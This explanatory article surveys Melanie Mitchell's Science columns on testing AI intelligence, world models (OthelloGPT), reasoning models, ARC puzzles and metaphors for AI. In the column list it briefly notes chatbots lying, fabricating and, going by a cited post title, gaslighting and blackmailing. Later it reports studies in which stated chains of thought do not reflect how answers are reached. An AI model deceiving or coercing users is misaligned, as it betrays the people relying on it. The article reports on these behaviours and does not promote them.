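# Melanie Mitchell's Science essays on AI's understanding and its metaphors

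## Mitchell's seven columns and the problem of testing AI, 2023

Melanie Mitchell is a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico that studies complex systems. Between July 2023 and July 2025 she wrote seven columns on artificial intelligence for "Expert Voices", a series in the journal *Science*. The use of chatbots such as ChatGPT was growing quickly at the time, and prominent researchers disagreed publicly about how close these systems had come to human intelligence. The columns cover the evidence on that question and the language people use to discuss it.

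Mitchell had worked on machine intelligence for decades by then. According to her website, she received her doctorate from the University of Michigan in 1990 and published papers with the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter between 1988 and 1995 on a program called Copycat. Copycat solved letter analogy puzzles such as "If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *ijk* change to?" Her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* explained the field to general readers.

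Mitchell, in *Essays and Book Reviews*, a page of the same website, gives the titles and dates of the columns:

- *How do we know how smart AI systems are?* (13 July 2023), on why high test scores do not establish humanlike intelligence.
- *AI's challenge of understanding the world* (10 November 2023), on whether language models contain internal models of the world.
- *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* (21 March 2024), on the lack of agreement about what "artificial general intelligence" means, at a time when companies and governments were making decisions based on it.
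- *The Turing test and our shifting conceptions of intelligence* (15 August 2024), on whether fluent conversation is proof of intelligence.
- *The metaphors of artificial intelligence* (14 November 2024), on how comparisons with minds, libraries and other things affect research, law and policy.
- *Artificial intelligence learns to reason* (20 March 2025), on models that produce intermediate steps before they answer.
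- *Why AI chatbots lie to us* (24 July 2025), on fabrication and other misbehaviour by chatbots. It was her last for the series, as she wrote in the newsletter post *Lying, gaslighting, & blackmailing*.

### How a large language model works

Most of the systems the columns discuss are large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT. An LLM is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers arranged in layers. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.

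Training starts from random numbers. Developers run huge amounts of human writing through the network, compare each prediction with the actual next token, and adjust the numbers to make the right token slightly more probable. The network picks up whatever regularities improve its predictions, and nobody enters facts or grammar rules by hand. Developers then train this "base model" further to hold a conversation and follow instructions. The blog post *What's going on inside so-called "reasoning model" LLMs* (2025) quotes a passage from Mitchell's sixth column that describes this sequence of pretraining and "post-training". To write a reply, the finished system selects a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

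Michal Kosinski of Stanford University gives an example of the procedure in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023). He asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, to complete a story in which a woman named Sam calls a friend to say she has found a bag full of something. GPT-4 continued with "money" in 79.5% of 1,000 runs. When Kosinski added one sentence before the story about a bag filled with popcorn, GPT-4 continued with "popcorn" in 98.8% of runs.

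Two features of this process matter for testing. The training text, which developers collect up to a date called the training cutoff, may include old exams and their answers. The output also depends on the exact wording of the input, including details that a person would ignore.

### The argument of July 2023

Mitchell's first column begins with a failed forecast by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who predicted in 1967 that the field would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. She then turns to two winners of the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science. Geoffrey Hinton had said of machines more intelligent than people, "I think they're very close to it now". Yoshua Bengio had written that superintelligent AI might be nearer than most people had expected a year earlier. Mitchell argued that claims this large need unusually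 good evidence, which neither conversation nor exam results supplied, though she did not say that either man was wrong.

Conversation is a poor way to test AI because people readily see a mind behind fluent text. Mitchell's example is ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that played a psychotherapist. Although it only filled in sentence templates, some users felt that it understood them and sympathised. Researchers call this tendency the ELIZA effect. It is harder to guard against with modern chatbots because developers design them to produce text that people judge to be good, as Shapira, Levy and colleagues point out in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023).

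Exams look more objective. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored highly on the Uniform Bar Exam for lawyers, the Graduate Record Exam and several high-school Advanced Placement tests. Mitchell called the performance impressive but gave three reasons not to interpret it like a person's score.

The first is data contamination, meaning that test questions may have been in the training text. OpenAI had checked for overlaps with a method called substring match. It stripped out spaces and symbols, took three random runs of 50 characters from each test question, and discarded the question if any of them occurred in the training data. A question that had appeared there with different names and numbers would pass this check. Mitchell's criticism comes from *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, a post on the blog AI Snake Oil, which describes the method and calls it "superficial and sloppy".

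It also had direct evidence of memorisation from Codeforces, a programming contest website. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. The programmer Horace He found that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. The bloggers repeated the test within 2021 and found that the model regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September but none from after 12 September. Given only a problem's title, and without internet access, it produced a link to the contest in which the problem had appeared.

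It is less clear how far this applies to the other exams. OpenAI's own Codeforces score used recent problems, and GPT-4 did badly on them, so contamination had not inflated that score. OpenAI appears to have used a freshly prepared test for the bar exam. Mitchell wrote only that there was "a reasonable possibility" of similar contamination elsewhere, and the evidence supports that limited claim.

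Her second reason is lack of robustness. A person who answers a question correctly can usually answer a close variant, but an LLM often could not. Christian Terwiesch, a professor at the Wharton business school, had given ChatGPT an exam question about finding the bottleneck in an iron ore factory. Knowledge at Wharton's *ChatGPT Passed an MBA Exam. What's Next?* quotes his verdict as "A+!" Mitchell took one of the questions he had graded A+, wrote a new one testing the same concept in different words, and got an incoherent answer.

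This example is weak evidence about GPT-4, because ChatGPT was running on an older model, GPT-3.5. A reader commented under the AI Snake Oil post that GPT-4 answered Mitchell's version correctly every time in a brief trial. Her other example did concern GPT-4, which "failed badly" on her variant of a physical reasoning test that Microsoft researchers had presented as a sign of general intelligence. Both examples are single questions, but larger experiments came later. Mitchell describes one of them, by researchers at Apple, in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026). They added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems, such as that five of the kiwis somebody picked were rather small, and every model they tested did substantially worse.

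The third reason is that benchmarks, the standard sets of questions developers use to compare their systems, can have flaws that allow "shortcut learning". This means that a system gets the right answers by using a statistical cue that has little to do with the ability being tested. Mitchell's clearest example is an image classifier for skin tumours. It identified malignant tumours well, partly because it used the presence of a ruler in the photograph as a cue, and photographs of harmless tumours tended not to include one. That cue would be useless in a clinic where nobody used rulers or everybody did. Language benchmarks had the same weakness. One system reached human-level scores on a reasoning test in which answer choices containing the word "not" were correct more often than the others.

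### The popcorn bag

Mitchell's longest example concerns theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people believe and want. Psychologists test it in children with false-belief tasks. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. The child is asked where Sally will look for it. To answer correctly that she will look in the basket, the child must distinguish where Sally believes the marble is from where it actually is.

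Kosinski first posted his study in February 2023. A version from March, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, added the newly released GPT-4 and reported results on 40 such tasks. A GPT-3 model from 2020 solved about 40% of them, GPT-3.5 solved 90% and GPT-4 solved 95%. In one of the stories, which Mitchell quotes, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside. She reads the label, and the model must complete a sentence about what she believes is in the bag. GPT-4 correctly answered "chocolate".

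The difficulty is that every character in the original stories held a false belief. A system that simply repeated the label would have passed the popcorn task without representing anybody's beliefs. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, tested this by changing the story so that Sam ought to know better. GPT-3.5 gave these probabilities for "chocolate" as the content of Sam's belief:

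| Version of the story | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| Original (correct answer: chocolate) | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her that it holds popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

The answers were also unstable in other ways. When Ullman asked about the transparent bag indirectly, through what Sam "loves eating", popcorn was the top answer, at 58%. In an earlier draft he had reported the opposite result for that prompt, and he traced the difference to an accidental double space in the text.

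Ullman altered only a couple of stories. Mitchell relies on a follow-up study by Shapira and colleagues, who systematically wrote such variants for all of Kosinski's tasks, 183 items in total. GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the original stories about moved objects, but 0% when the containers were transparent and 0% when the object sat on top of the containers, in plain view of anyone entering the room. An older GPT-3 model had scored 66.7% and 71.4% on those two variants. This part of the test had 73 items across five kinds of story, so each percentage rests on few examples, but a drop from 97.5% to zero is hard to attribute to chance. Shapira and colleagues concluded that the models relied on "shallow heuristics". One explanation they suggest is that training to be helpful leads a model to treat every detail in a prompt as important, including a label that Sam cannot read.

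Kosinski answered by making his own test stricter. In the revised version, each false-belief story comes with three controls in which the character's belief is true, for instance because Sam has looked into the bag. All four stories also have reversed versions, and a model must get all 16 answers right to pass the task. GPT-3.5's score fell from 90% to 20%, and GPT-4's fell from 95% to 75%, about the level of a six-year-old. Most of GPT-3.5's original result was therefore an artefact of the test, as Mitchell's argument would predict. GPT-4's result held up much better than her column suggests, although the new controls for the popcorn type of task did not include a transparent bag.

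Ullman and Kosinski still disagreed about how to count the failures. Ullman argued that they should outweigh the average. If a machine gets a hundred easy multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody should credit it with 99% of multiplication, because the failure suggests that it never learned the procedure. Kosinski replied that a failure can have other causes, and that a model may fail on the transparent bag because it lacks the concept of transparency. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, found some support for him. They altered the story one step at a time, and their results suggest that models often failed to infer that a person who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. Whether such errors are failures of theory of mind depends on how one defines the term. Ullman includes the link between seeing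 and knowing, which young children grasp.

### Methods from research on children and animals

Mitchell took her remedy from psychology. The developmental psychologist Michael Frank had observed that his field has long experience studying children, who cannot simply report how their minds work. He proposed giving a system several versions of each test item, to check robustness, and systematically varying the underlying concept, to check whether the system generalises. Developmental psychologists do much the same to find out whether a child has understood something or only learned the expected reply. Mitchell remarked that AI researchers rarely took these ordinary precautions. She had used them herself in ConceptARC, a set of visual puzzles she published with colleagues in 2023, which tests each concept through many problems.

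The standard warning from animal research is Clever Hans, the horse in the title of Shapira and colleagues' paper, who seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended hints from the people around him. His answers were correct, so only changing the test conditions could reveal how he produced them. Mitchell included research on animals when she called for AI researchers to collaborate with cognitive scientists. She also asked for openness about training data, which she thought would depend on open-source models. Without that openness, outsiders cannot tell whether a test was in a model's training data, and, as Shapira and colleagues note, they cannot refute the claim that an ability "emerged" on its own.

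In an August 2026 interview with Quanta Magazine, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, Mitchell still argued that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition.

Varied test items can expose a shortcut, but they give only indirect evidence of what a model computes when it succeeds. More direct evidence requires looking inside the network. Sahin, Webb and Frankland did this in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (2026), using two open models that pass classic false-belief tasks. They found components that detect when a representation no longer matches the world. Largely the same components did this whether the representation was a person's belief, an outdated photograph or a copied variable in Python code. This mechanism is more general than a memorised false-belief story, though the paper leaves open whether the models also have machinery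 specific to beliefs.

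## The November 2023 essay on whether AI understands the world

Mitchell opens *AI's challenge of understanding the world* (2023), her second column, with a story that a Tesla owner posted on Twitter. His car, while driving itself, kept braking abruptly at one spot for no apparent reason. Then he noticed a roadside billboard showing a sheriff holding up a stop sign. The car's vision system had recognised the sign but not that it was part of an advertisement.

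Mitchell's diagnosis is that AI systems seem to lack rich world models. A world model is an internal representation of how some part of the world works, which a system can use to predict, plan and answer new questions. Cognitive scientists widely agree that people have such models but dispute how the brain implements them. The models represent what causes events, not only which events tend to occur together. A driver can use hers to predict what will happen if she brakes, plan in an unfamiliar situation, and later consider what would have happened if she had not stopped in time. People also have models of themselves, which let them explain their own decisions.

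Nobody programs a world model into an LLM, and its training only rewards correct predictions of the next token. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, claimed that world models form anyway. In an interview that Mitchell quotes, he called text "a projection of the world". He said that a network that learns to predict text very accurately acquires "a compressed, abstract, usable representation" of the world, including people's hopes and motivations. Mitchell called this a provocative hypothesis and asked what evidence supported it. Her Tesla story is not evidence against the hypothesis, because the car's vision system did not learn from text.

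She had already surveyed the wider debate with David Krakauer, a colleague at the Santa Fe Institute, in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022), which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2023. They cite a 2022 poll that asked language researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of 480 respondents, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. Those who agreed pointed to the models' performance and its steady improvement as they grew larger. Sceptics replied that the models had learned the form of language without its meaning, as when an LLM uses the word "tickle" correctly without ever having felt a tickle.

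Mitchell and Krakauer thought that neither side had adequate tests. They compared the growth of human understanding to the history of astronomy. Ptolemy predicted the positions of the planets with an elaborate system of circles moving on circles, Kepler replaced it with ellipses, and Newton explained the ellipses by gravity. Each account was more compact than the last, and Newton's gave a cause. Mitchell and Krakauer also raised the possibility that a huge system of statistical correlations might amount to a new, nonhuman kind of understanding, better than ours at some problems and worse at others. In the column, Mitchell says little about this possibility and asks the narrower question of whether *humanlike* world models have emerged.

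### The Othello experiment

Most of the column's evidence comes from *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), a study of a small language model trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly give the state of the board.

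The researchers generated 20 million games by choosing each move at random from the legal ones. They used these games to train OthelloGPT, an eight-layer network of the same type as an LLM, to predict the next move. Its input was only the names of moves, such as F5 followed by F6. Each name was a token, and there were 60 of them, one for each square that starts empty. (Mitchell's column gives 64, the number of squares on the board.) Nothing in the input indicated that the names referred to a grid, that there were two players or that discs changed colour.

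The trained network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on data without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the copy's error rate was only 0.02%.

The researchers trained probes to find out whether the network represented the state of the board. A probe is a small classifier that takes the activity of one layer as input and outputs whether a given square is black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums, were wrong at least 20% of the time. Nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, were wrong on only 1.7% of squares at the best layer. The same kind of probe was wrong on about 26% of squares when applied to an untrained copy of OthelloGPT.

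A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, the researchers took a partly played game, picked a square, and adjusted the network's activity in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed. Then they let the network finish its prediction. If the network used the encoded board, it should predict the moves that were legal on the altered board.

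It did, and in 1,000 such tests the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves and missed legal ones, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. In another 1,000 tests, the altered boards could not arise in any legal game, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second set is especially persuasive because no game in the training data could have led to such a board.

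Mitchell called the result "a fascinating proof of principle" but saw "a chasm" between it and Sutskever's claim about ChatGPT. She argued that even for Othello, a humanlike world model would encode the rules as well as the board, support reasoning about strategy, handle unusual moves and new versions of the game, and help the system explain its choices.

Part of this standard is unfair to OthelloGPT, because it was trained on random games, which contain no strategy to learn. Li and colleagues trained another version on games from human championships, and its predictions depended on many squares that had nothing to do with whether a move was legal. Her objection about scale is stronger. An Othello board has 64 squares with three possible states each, and researchers can calculate the correct state of every one, but they have no comparable set of correct answers for the world that ChatGPT's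 training text describes.

### Linear probes and the bag of heuristics

In her February 2025 newsletter post *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell returned to the experiment and wrote that the original paper had not impressed her when she first read it. She doubted the evidence from the nonlinear probes, which had reached about 98% accuracy. Such a probe learns from examples of correct board states, so even if OthelloGPT's activity contained only a compressed list of the moves, a powerful enough probe could calculate the board from it. The poor results on the untrained copy and the success of the interventions both count against this explanation, but success with a linear probe would be better evidence because a linear probe is too simple to do the calculation.

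In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) got linear probes to work by changing only the labels. Instead of "black", "white" and "empty", their probes classified squares as "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player whose turn it was. Accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.5%. OthelloGPT had evidently encoded whether each disc belonged to that player. Recovering a disc's colour from that requires combining it with whose turn it is, which a linear probe cannot do because it only computes a weighted sum.

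The discovery also made the interventions simpler. To change a square from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a single vector to the activity at each layer:

x′ = x + αd

Here x is the original activity, d is the probe's direction for "mine", and α sets the size of the change. Changing the activity this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and worked about as well as the earlier method. Mitchell and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove the paper's claims, and she wrote that she was "quite impressed" by the paper.

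A complication came in mid-2024 from a group of students in a training programme that Nanda had created. They looked at how OthelloGPT works out the board and found many narrow rules, each of which applied to a small part of it. Mitchell's post describes one that they traced to a single neuron. In plain words:

> If the latest move was A4, and there are discs on B4 and C4, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "yours".

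This guess is reasonable because a disc on A4 often traps the discs beside it, which then belong to the player who has just moved. But it is wrong when the move trapped discs along a diagonal and left the row unchanged. The rule also applies only to this row, so the network needs other rules for the same pattern elsewhere. Individual rules make mistakes and sometimes contradict each other, but together they nearly always produce the right board. The students called this a "bag of heuristics". They presented it as their best guess and could not rule out that the network also contained a single compact procedure.

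Nanda and colleagues had already found a hint of this. From around the middle of a game, OthelloGPT often determined the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it correctly represented the whole board. It apparently had simpler ways to find legal moves when few empty squares remained.

The finding matters because of what Mitchell means by a world model. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025), she borrows a scale from Jacob Andreas, a professor at MIT, which ranks models by the questions they can answer:

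| Type of model | Example for the solar system | What it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Look-up table | A list of stored answers | Only the questions on the list |
| Map | A diagram of the planets | Which planet is closest to the Sun |
| Orrery | A mechanical model with moving planets | Where the planets will be relative to each other at another time |
| Simulator | A program that calculates gravity | How Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were heavier |

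Mitchell thought that LLMs had representations resembling maps, such as the relative locations of places, and perhaps some resembling orreries, such as a record of who is doing what in a story. She knew of little evidence for anything like a simulator. OthelloGPT's encoding of the board met two of her conditions for a world model because it affected the network's output and was relevant to its task. But if the students were right, the encoding was not abstract or easy to use for other purposes, and it would not transfer to a ten-by-ten board. In that case, it was closer to Ptolemy's circles than to Newton's law. She concluded that there was not yet strong evidence for abstract world models in LLMs.

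One reason for caution about this conclusion is that OthelloGPT may have too few layers to use a better method. A person would replay the game move by move and update the board each time. Nanda and colleagues point out that a network of this type would need about 60 layers to do that for a full game, and OthelloGPT has eight. Its bag of heuristics may therefore reflect the few steps it can perform rather than a general limit of learning from sequences. Mitchell similarly suspects that people form abstract models because limited memory, speed and energy force them to, whereas a large network has room for enormous numbers of specific rules.

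The other reason is that more than one network learns the encoding. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello. The models learned very similar features of the board, and the researchers could match these to the actual board without supervision with up to 99% accuracy. They consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than earlier studies offered. The result makes it hard to doubt that the encoding exists, but it does not show whether the models compute it with a compact procedure or a bag of heuristics.

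### Reasoning models and tests of abstraction

Reasoning models partly escape the limit on steps. Developers train them to produce a "chain of thought", a long series of intermediate steps written as text, before answering. Each step becomes input for the next, so the computation can continue for much longer than one pass through the layers. Mitchell's March 2025 column, *Artificial intelligence learns to reason*, is about these models.

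According to *What's going on inside so-called "reasoning model" LLMs*, Mitchell called reasoning models' performance in mathematics, science and programming "undeniably impressive", but she cautioned that the field seemed to equate reasoning with "generating plausible-sounding natural-language steps". People reason in many ways, using memorised procedures, rules of thumb, analogy and sometimes strict deduction. Researchers had also done little to test the models on problems without clear answers or well-defined steps, which she thought included most real-world problems.

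Later research gave her reason to doubt that a chain of thought describes how a model reaches its answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes several such studies. In one, replacing correct chains of thought with incorrect or irrelevant ones did not worsen a model's performance on a formal reasoning task. In another, between 30% and 60% of the steps had minimal effect on open models' answers to mathematics questions. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed some of the critical research as "wrong". He said that a well-known failure Apple researchers had reported came from a quirk in the training of models that were already obsolete.

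Mitchell's group looked for evidence in the rules that models output. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, used ConceptARC, a set of puzzles that Mitchell helped create in 2023. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation, and the solver must apply the same transformation to a new grid. The 480 puzzles cover 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside". OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1% of them when given the grids as numbers, and people, who saw images, solved 73.0%.

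The researchers also asked for the rule behind each answer and judged whether it captured the intended concept. In one puzzle, the rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, which is what a person wrote. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. Gemini's rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid, because the numbers were arbitrary labels. Even the best models captured the intended concept considerably less often than people did.

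When the models received images, accuracy instead understated how well they recognised the concepts. Here o3 solved only 5.6% of the puzzles, or 29.2% when it could run Python code, yet many of the rules that the models stated were correct. They had often recognised the concept but failed to draw the grid. The comparison with people is not entirely fair, because the order of the numbers was a real pattern in the text that the models received. The researchers describe rules like Gemini's as different from the ones people use, not as incorrect.

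A newer test, described in *PotARCin* (2026) by Beger, Yi and Mitchell, asks whether a model can use a rule in several ways once it has inferred it. The puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a well-known benchmark of the same kind. For each of 400 puzzles, a model had to complete five tasks:

- write a program that carries out the rule;
- decide which of five new examples follow it;
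- create an example of its own;
- repair a faulty example;
- work backwards from a result to a possible starting grid.

Five models from 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles in the usual format, but completed all five tasks for only 21% to 58%. On 50 new puzzles that the researchers made by hand, the models completed all five tasks for 1% to 8%.

Some of this drop is arithmetic. A model that passes each task 90% of the time, independently, will pass all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). The researchers also used low reasoning settings for most models and did not measure how often people complete all five tasks. Their most telling result, which does not depend on the combined score, is that models frequently contradicted a rule they had correctly written as a program. A person who can state a rule precisely could usually recognise an example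 that breaks it.

### "Jagged intelligence" and the results of 2026

By June 2026, in her essay for The Yale Review, Mitchell had adopted the term "jagged intelligence" for this unevenness. People who are good at one task are often good at similar ones, but an AI system may do excellent work on one problem and fail unexpectedly on another that looks much the same to us. She quotes Sutskever, who said in late 2025, "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people." He had not withdrawn his claim that language models learn about the world, but this was a large concession from the person whose optimism the 2023 column had questioned. Mitchell concluded that whatever world models these systems may have "are not like ours".

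Some of the performance limits that sceptics had described no longer hold. Mitchell had listed adapting to new situations as a hallmark of human understanding, and each ARC puzzle has its own rule, which the solver must infer from a few examples. The best program in a 2024 competition on the original ARC puzzles solved about 54% of them. Beger and colleagues report that a pre-release version of o3 then solved 88% of a different set of 100 puzzles. By 2026 Beger, Yi and Mitchell described the benchmark as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models had little room left to improve.

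In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a well-known geometry question that Paul Erdős had left open. The model combined two areas of mathematics in a way that people had hardly tried. Nobody had solved the problem before, so the model could not have retrieved a finished solution. This counts against the simplest version of the view that LLMs only reproduce what they have stored, but not against the version in which they combine stored patterns in new ways. Mitchell discussed the result in an interview with Quanta Magazine that summer. She was willing to call the combination creative, but it reminded her of a 1970s program that generated hundreds of mathematical ideas, most of them junk, and left a person to pick out the interesting ones. She did not know how many wrong paths the new model had taken or how it had recognised the right one.

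These successes do not confirm Sutskever's original claim either, which was about what a network learns from predicting the next word. Reasoning models receive extensive further training, often on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, so their results cannot show what prediction alone would have produced.

They also leave open the reservation she expressed in March 2025 about less clearly defined problems. Her example in the interview is radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training as radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. Ten years later, AI systems can beat doctors on benchmarks of medical images, but there is a shortage of radiologists. Mitchell's explanation is that a real job is "much more open-ended" than a series of well-defined tasks. The shortage is only indirect evidence for this, since it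 also depends on how many people enter the profession, and she wondered whether Hinton's forecast had contributed to it.

The models' successes and failures don't settle whether their internal representations resemble ours. The chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 largely by searching through enormous numbers of positions, which no human player does. A person who understands the world well might be unable to interpret a medical scan. Evidence from inside the networks is more relevant, but it is mixed. OthelloGPT seems to rely on many local rules, while the mechanism that Sahin, Webb and Frankland found for false-belief tasks was more general.

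Both findings come from models that researchers could examine freely, namely a small network trained on one game and two open language models. Outsiders have little access to the strongest systems, whose developers do not even publish the raw chains of thought, as Quanta Magazine notes. Mitchell told the magazine that she hoped interpretability research would eventually explain what such systems can and cannot do, but she did not think anyone had yet worked out the right way to do it.

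## The November 2024 essay on metaphors, and the copyright dispute

Before she turned to metaphors, Mitchell wrote two columns in 2024 about terms that people used confidently without agreeing on what they meant. Her March column is about artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI had made AGI its mission, the UK government mentioned it in its national AI strategy, and Elon Musk was suing OpenAI in a case that centred on whether GPT-4 qualified as AGI. Mitchell showed that the definition had narrowed over the years. In 1970 Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that could grease a car as well as read Shakespeare. Researchers then learned that it is much easier to write a program that wins at chess than to build a robot that folds laundry. Demis Hassabis, a cofounder of DeepMind, defines AGI by "cognitive" tasks only, and OpenAI's definition covers "most economically valuable work", which leaves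 room to exclude manual jobs.

Mitchell also objected to the idea of intelligence behind these definitions. AI researchers often describe intelligence as skill at reaching a goal, which makes it sound like a quantity that a machine could keep increasing. Most people who study human and animal minds see it as a mixture of general and specialised abilities that depends on a body, emotions and other people. Xu Bowen, a doctoral student who translated the column into Chinese, replied that "general" had originally meant only that a system was not built for one domain, and that an AGI system could have many conflicting goals learned from its surroundings. He agreed that the field still lacked a clear definition. Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego reports that four scholars there have since argued in *Nature* that AGI already exists.

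In August, Mitchell (2024) revisited Alan Turing's 1950 paper in *The Turing Test and our shifting conceptions of intelligence*. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with an "imitation game", in which a judge converses with a computer and a person and tries to tell them apart. The blogger afairless (2024), in *What I Read*, quotes Mitchell's prediction that the test would become "yet another casualty of our shifting conceptions of intelligence". The same had happened with chess. Some scholars thought only a generally intelligent machine could beat people at it, until a narrow program did. Mitchell has good reason to revise the standard when a machine succeeds in an unexpected way, but neither column specifies a result that would satisfy her.

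### What the metaphors bring out and hide

Mitchell restated the argument of her November column, *The metaphors of artificial intelligence*, in The Yale Review in 2026, drawing on the cognitive linguist George Lakoff, who holds that metaphor is a way of thinking and not just a way of speaking. People understand something abstract by applying what they know about something familiar. For example, English speakers treat time as money when they spend, save or waste it, which makes an idle afternoon seem like a loss. Nerlich (2024), in *Hunting for AI metaphors*, warns that metaphors can create an illusion of knowledge. That risk is high when the familiar thing is a mind, because people all have minds without fully understanding how they work.

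In 2023, Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist and pioneer of neural networks, compared ChatGPT to a space alien that had suddenly appeared and could talk to us "in an eerily human way". The metaphor prepares people for mistakes that no human would make, but it obscures the system's origins in human writing and still presents the system as an individual.

The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, including Margaret Mitchell (not Melanie), introduced the term "stochastic parrot" in 2021. They described a language model as a system that stitches together text according to probability, "without any reference to meaning". The phrase explains how fluent text can be empty, but it doesn't convey how much a system can learn in order to predict text well.

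In Windows on Theory's *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak makes this objection with figures for two sizes of GPT-3. The smaller model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 14%, and the larger one 17.7%. The larger model was only slightly better at parroting text, but it solved 94.2% of three-digit subtractions, compared with 9.2% for the smaller one. These figures show that a small gain in prediction can bring a large gain in ability, but not that the larger model understood what numbers mean, which is the point that Bender and her colleagues disputed.

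The writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT "a blurry JPEG of the web" in *The New Yorker* in February 2023. A JPEG file saves space by discarding some of an image's detail. An LLM is likewise far smaller than the text it learned from, so it keeps an approximation and fills the gaps with plausible guesses. The comparison explains well why LLMs invent facts. Chiang also asked what use a blurry copy was to anyone who still had the original. Barak answers that ChatGPT already had 100 million users, who evidently found it useful.

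The philosopher Shannon Vallor prefers to compare AI to a mirror, the central image of her book *The AI Mirror*. The comparison highlights how much of a system's output reflects what people have already written, including their prejudices. In a 2025 review for the TLS, a literary weekly, Mitchell quotes Vallor's remark that "an AI tool is dark inside". But the metaphor doesn't explain how OpenAI's model combined two areas of mathematics to solve the unit distance problem, since a mirror only reflects what is in front of it.

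Companies mostly describe AI as an assistant, as in the name of Microsoft's Copilot. This comparison correctly implies that the system takes instructions and helps with many kinds of work. But it also encourages users to rely on the system as they would on a competent person, who can usually tell when a task is beyond her ability. Mitchell notes that AI systems can't reliably tell when to be uncertain. Nerlich found disgruntled users comparing AI to a smart, drunk intern.

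All these comparisons concern a single system and what is or isn't inside it. The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues instead call LLMs a "cultural technology" that, like writing, the printing press or the library, gives people access to what others have learned. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi added markets and bureaucracies to the comparison, since these process information from huge numbers of people and help them coordinate. This view draws attention to whose writing the models use and who benefits from it. It also suggests gradual social change rather than the sudden arrival of a new being.

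Its weakness is that it explains little about what is new. Barak points out that people use ChatGPT as a tutor, a researcher and a coding assistant, and that markets and bureaucracies do none of these jobs. A library also does not write a program, run it and correct the errors. Mitchell discussed most of these comparisons, along with the role-play account, in a February interview with the podcast Many Minds (2026) that drew on her column.

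### Why people describe AI as a mind

Mitchell calls many of the most common descriptions of AI "AI-as-mind" metaphors. The education researcher Neil Selwyn, summarizing the column in *AI … Minding Our Language* (Critical Studies of Education & Technology), explains that they include technical terms such as "machine learning" and "neural network". Specialists use these terms so routinely that they hardly notice the comparison.

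These metaphors dominate partly because companies design chatbots to write fluently and call themselves "I". Another reason is the field's name, which Mitchell calls "AI's original sin". In the 1950s John McCarthy pushed for "artificial intelligence", while Herbert Simon and Allen Newell preferred "complex information processing", which would have suggested something closer to a bureaucracy than a person.

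Nobody can test how people would have reacted to ChatGPT under the other name, but the ELIZA effect suggests that the design matters more than the name, since replies in ordinary sentences were enough to produce the effect.

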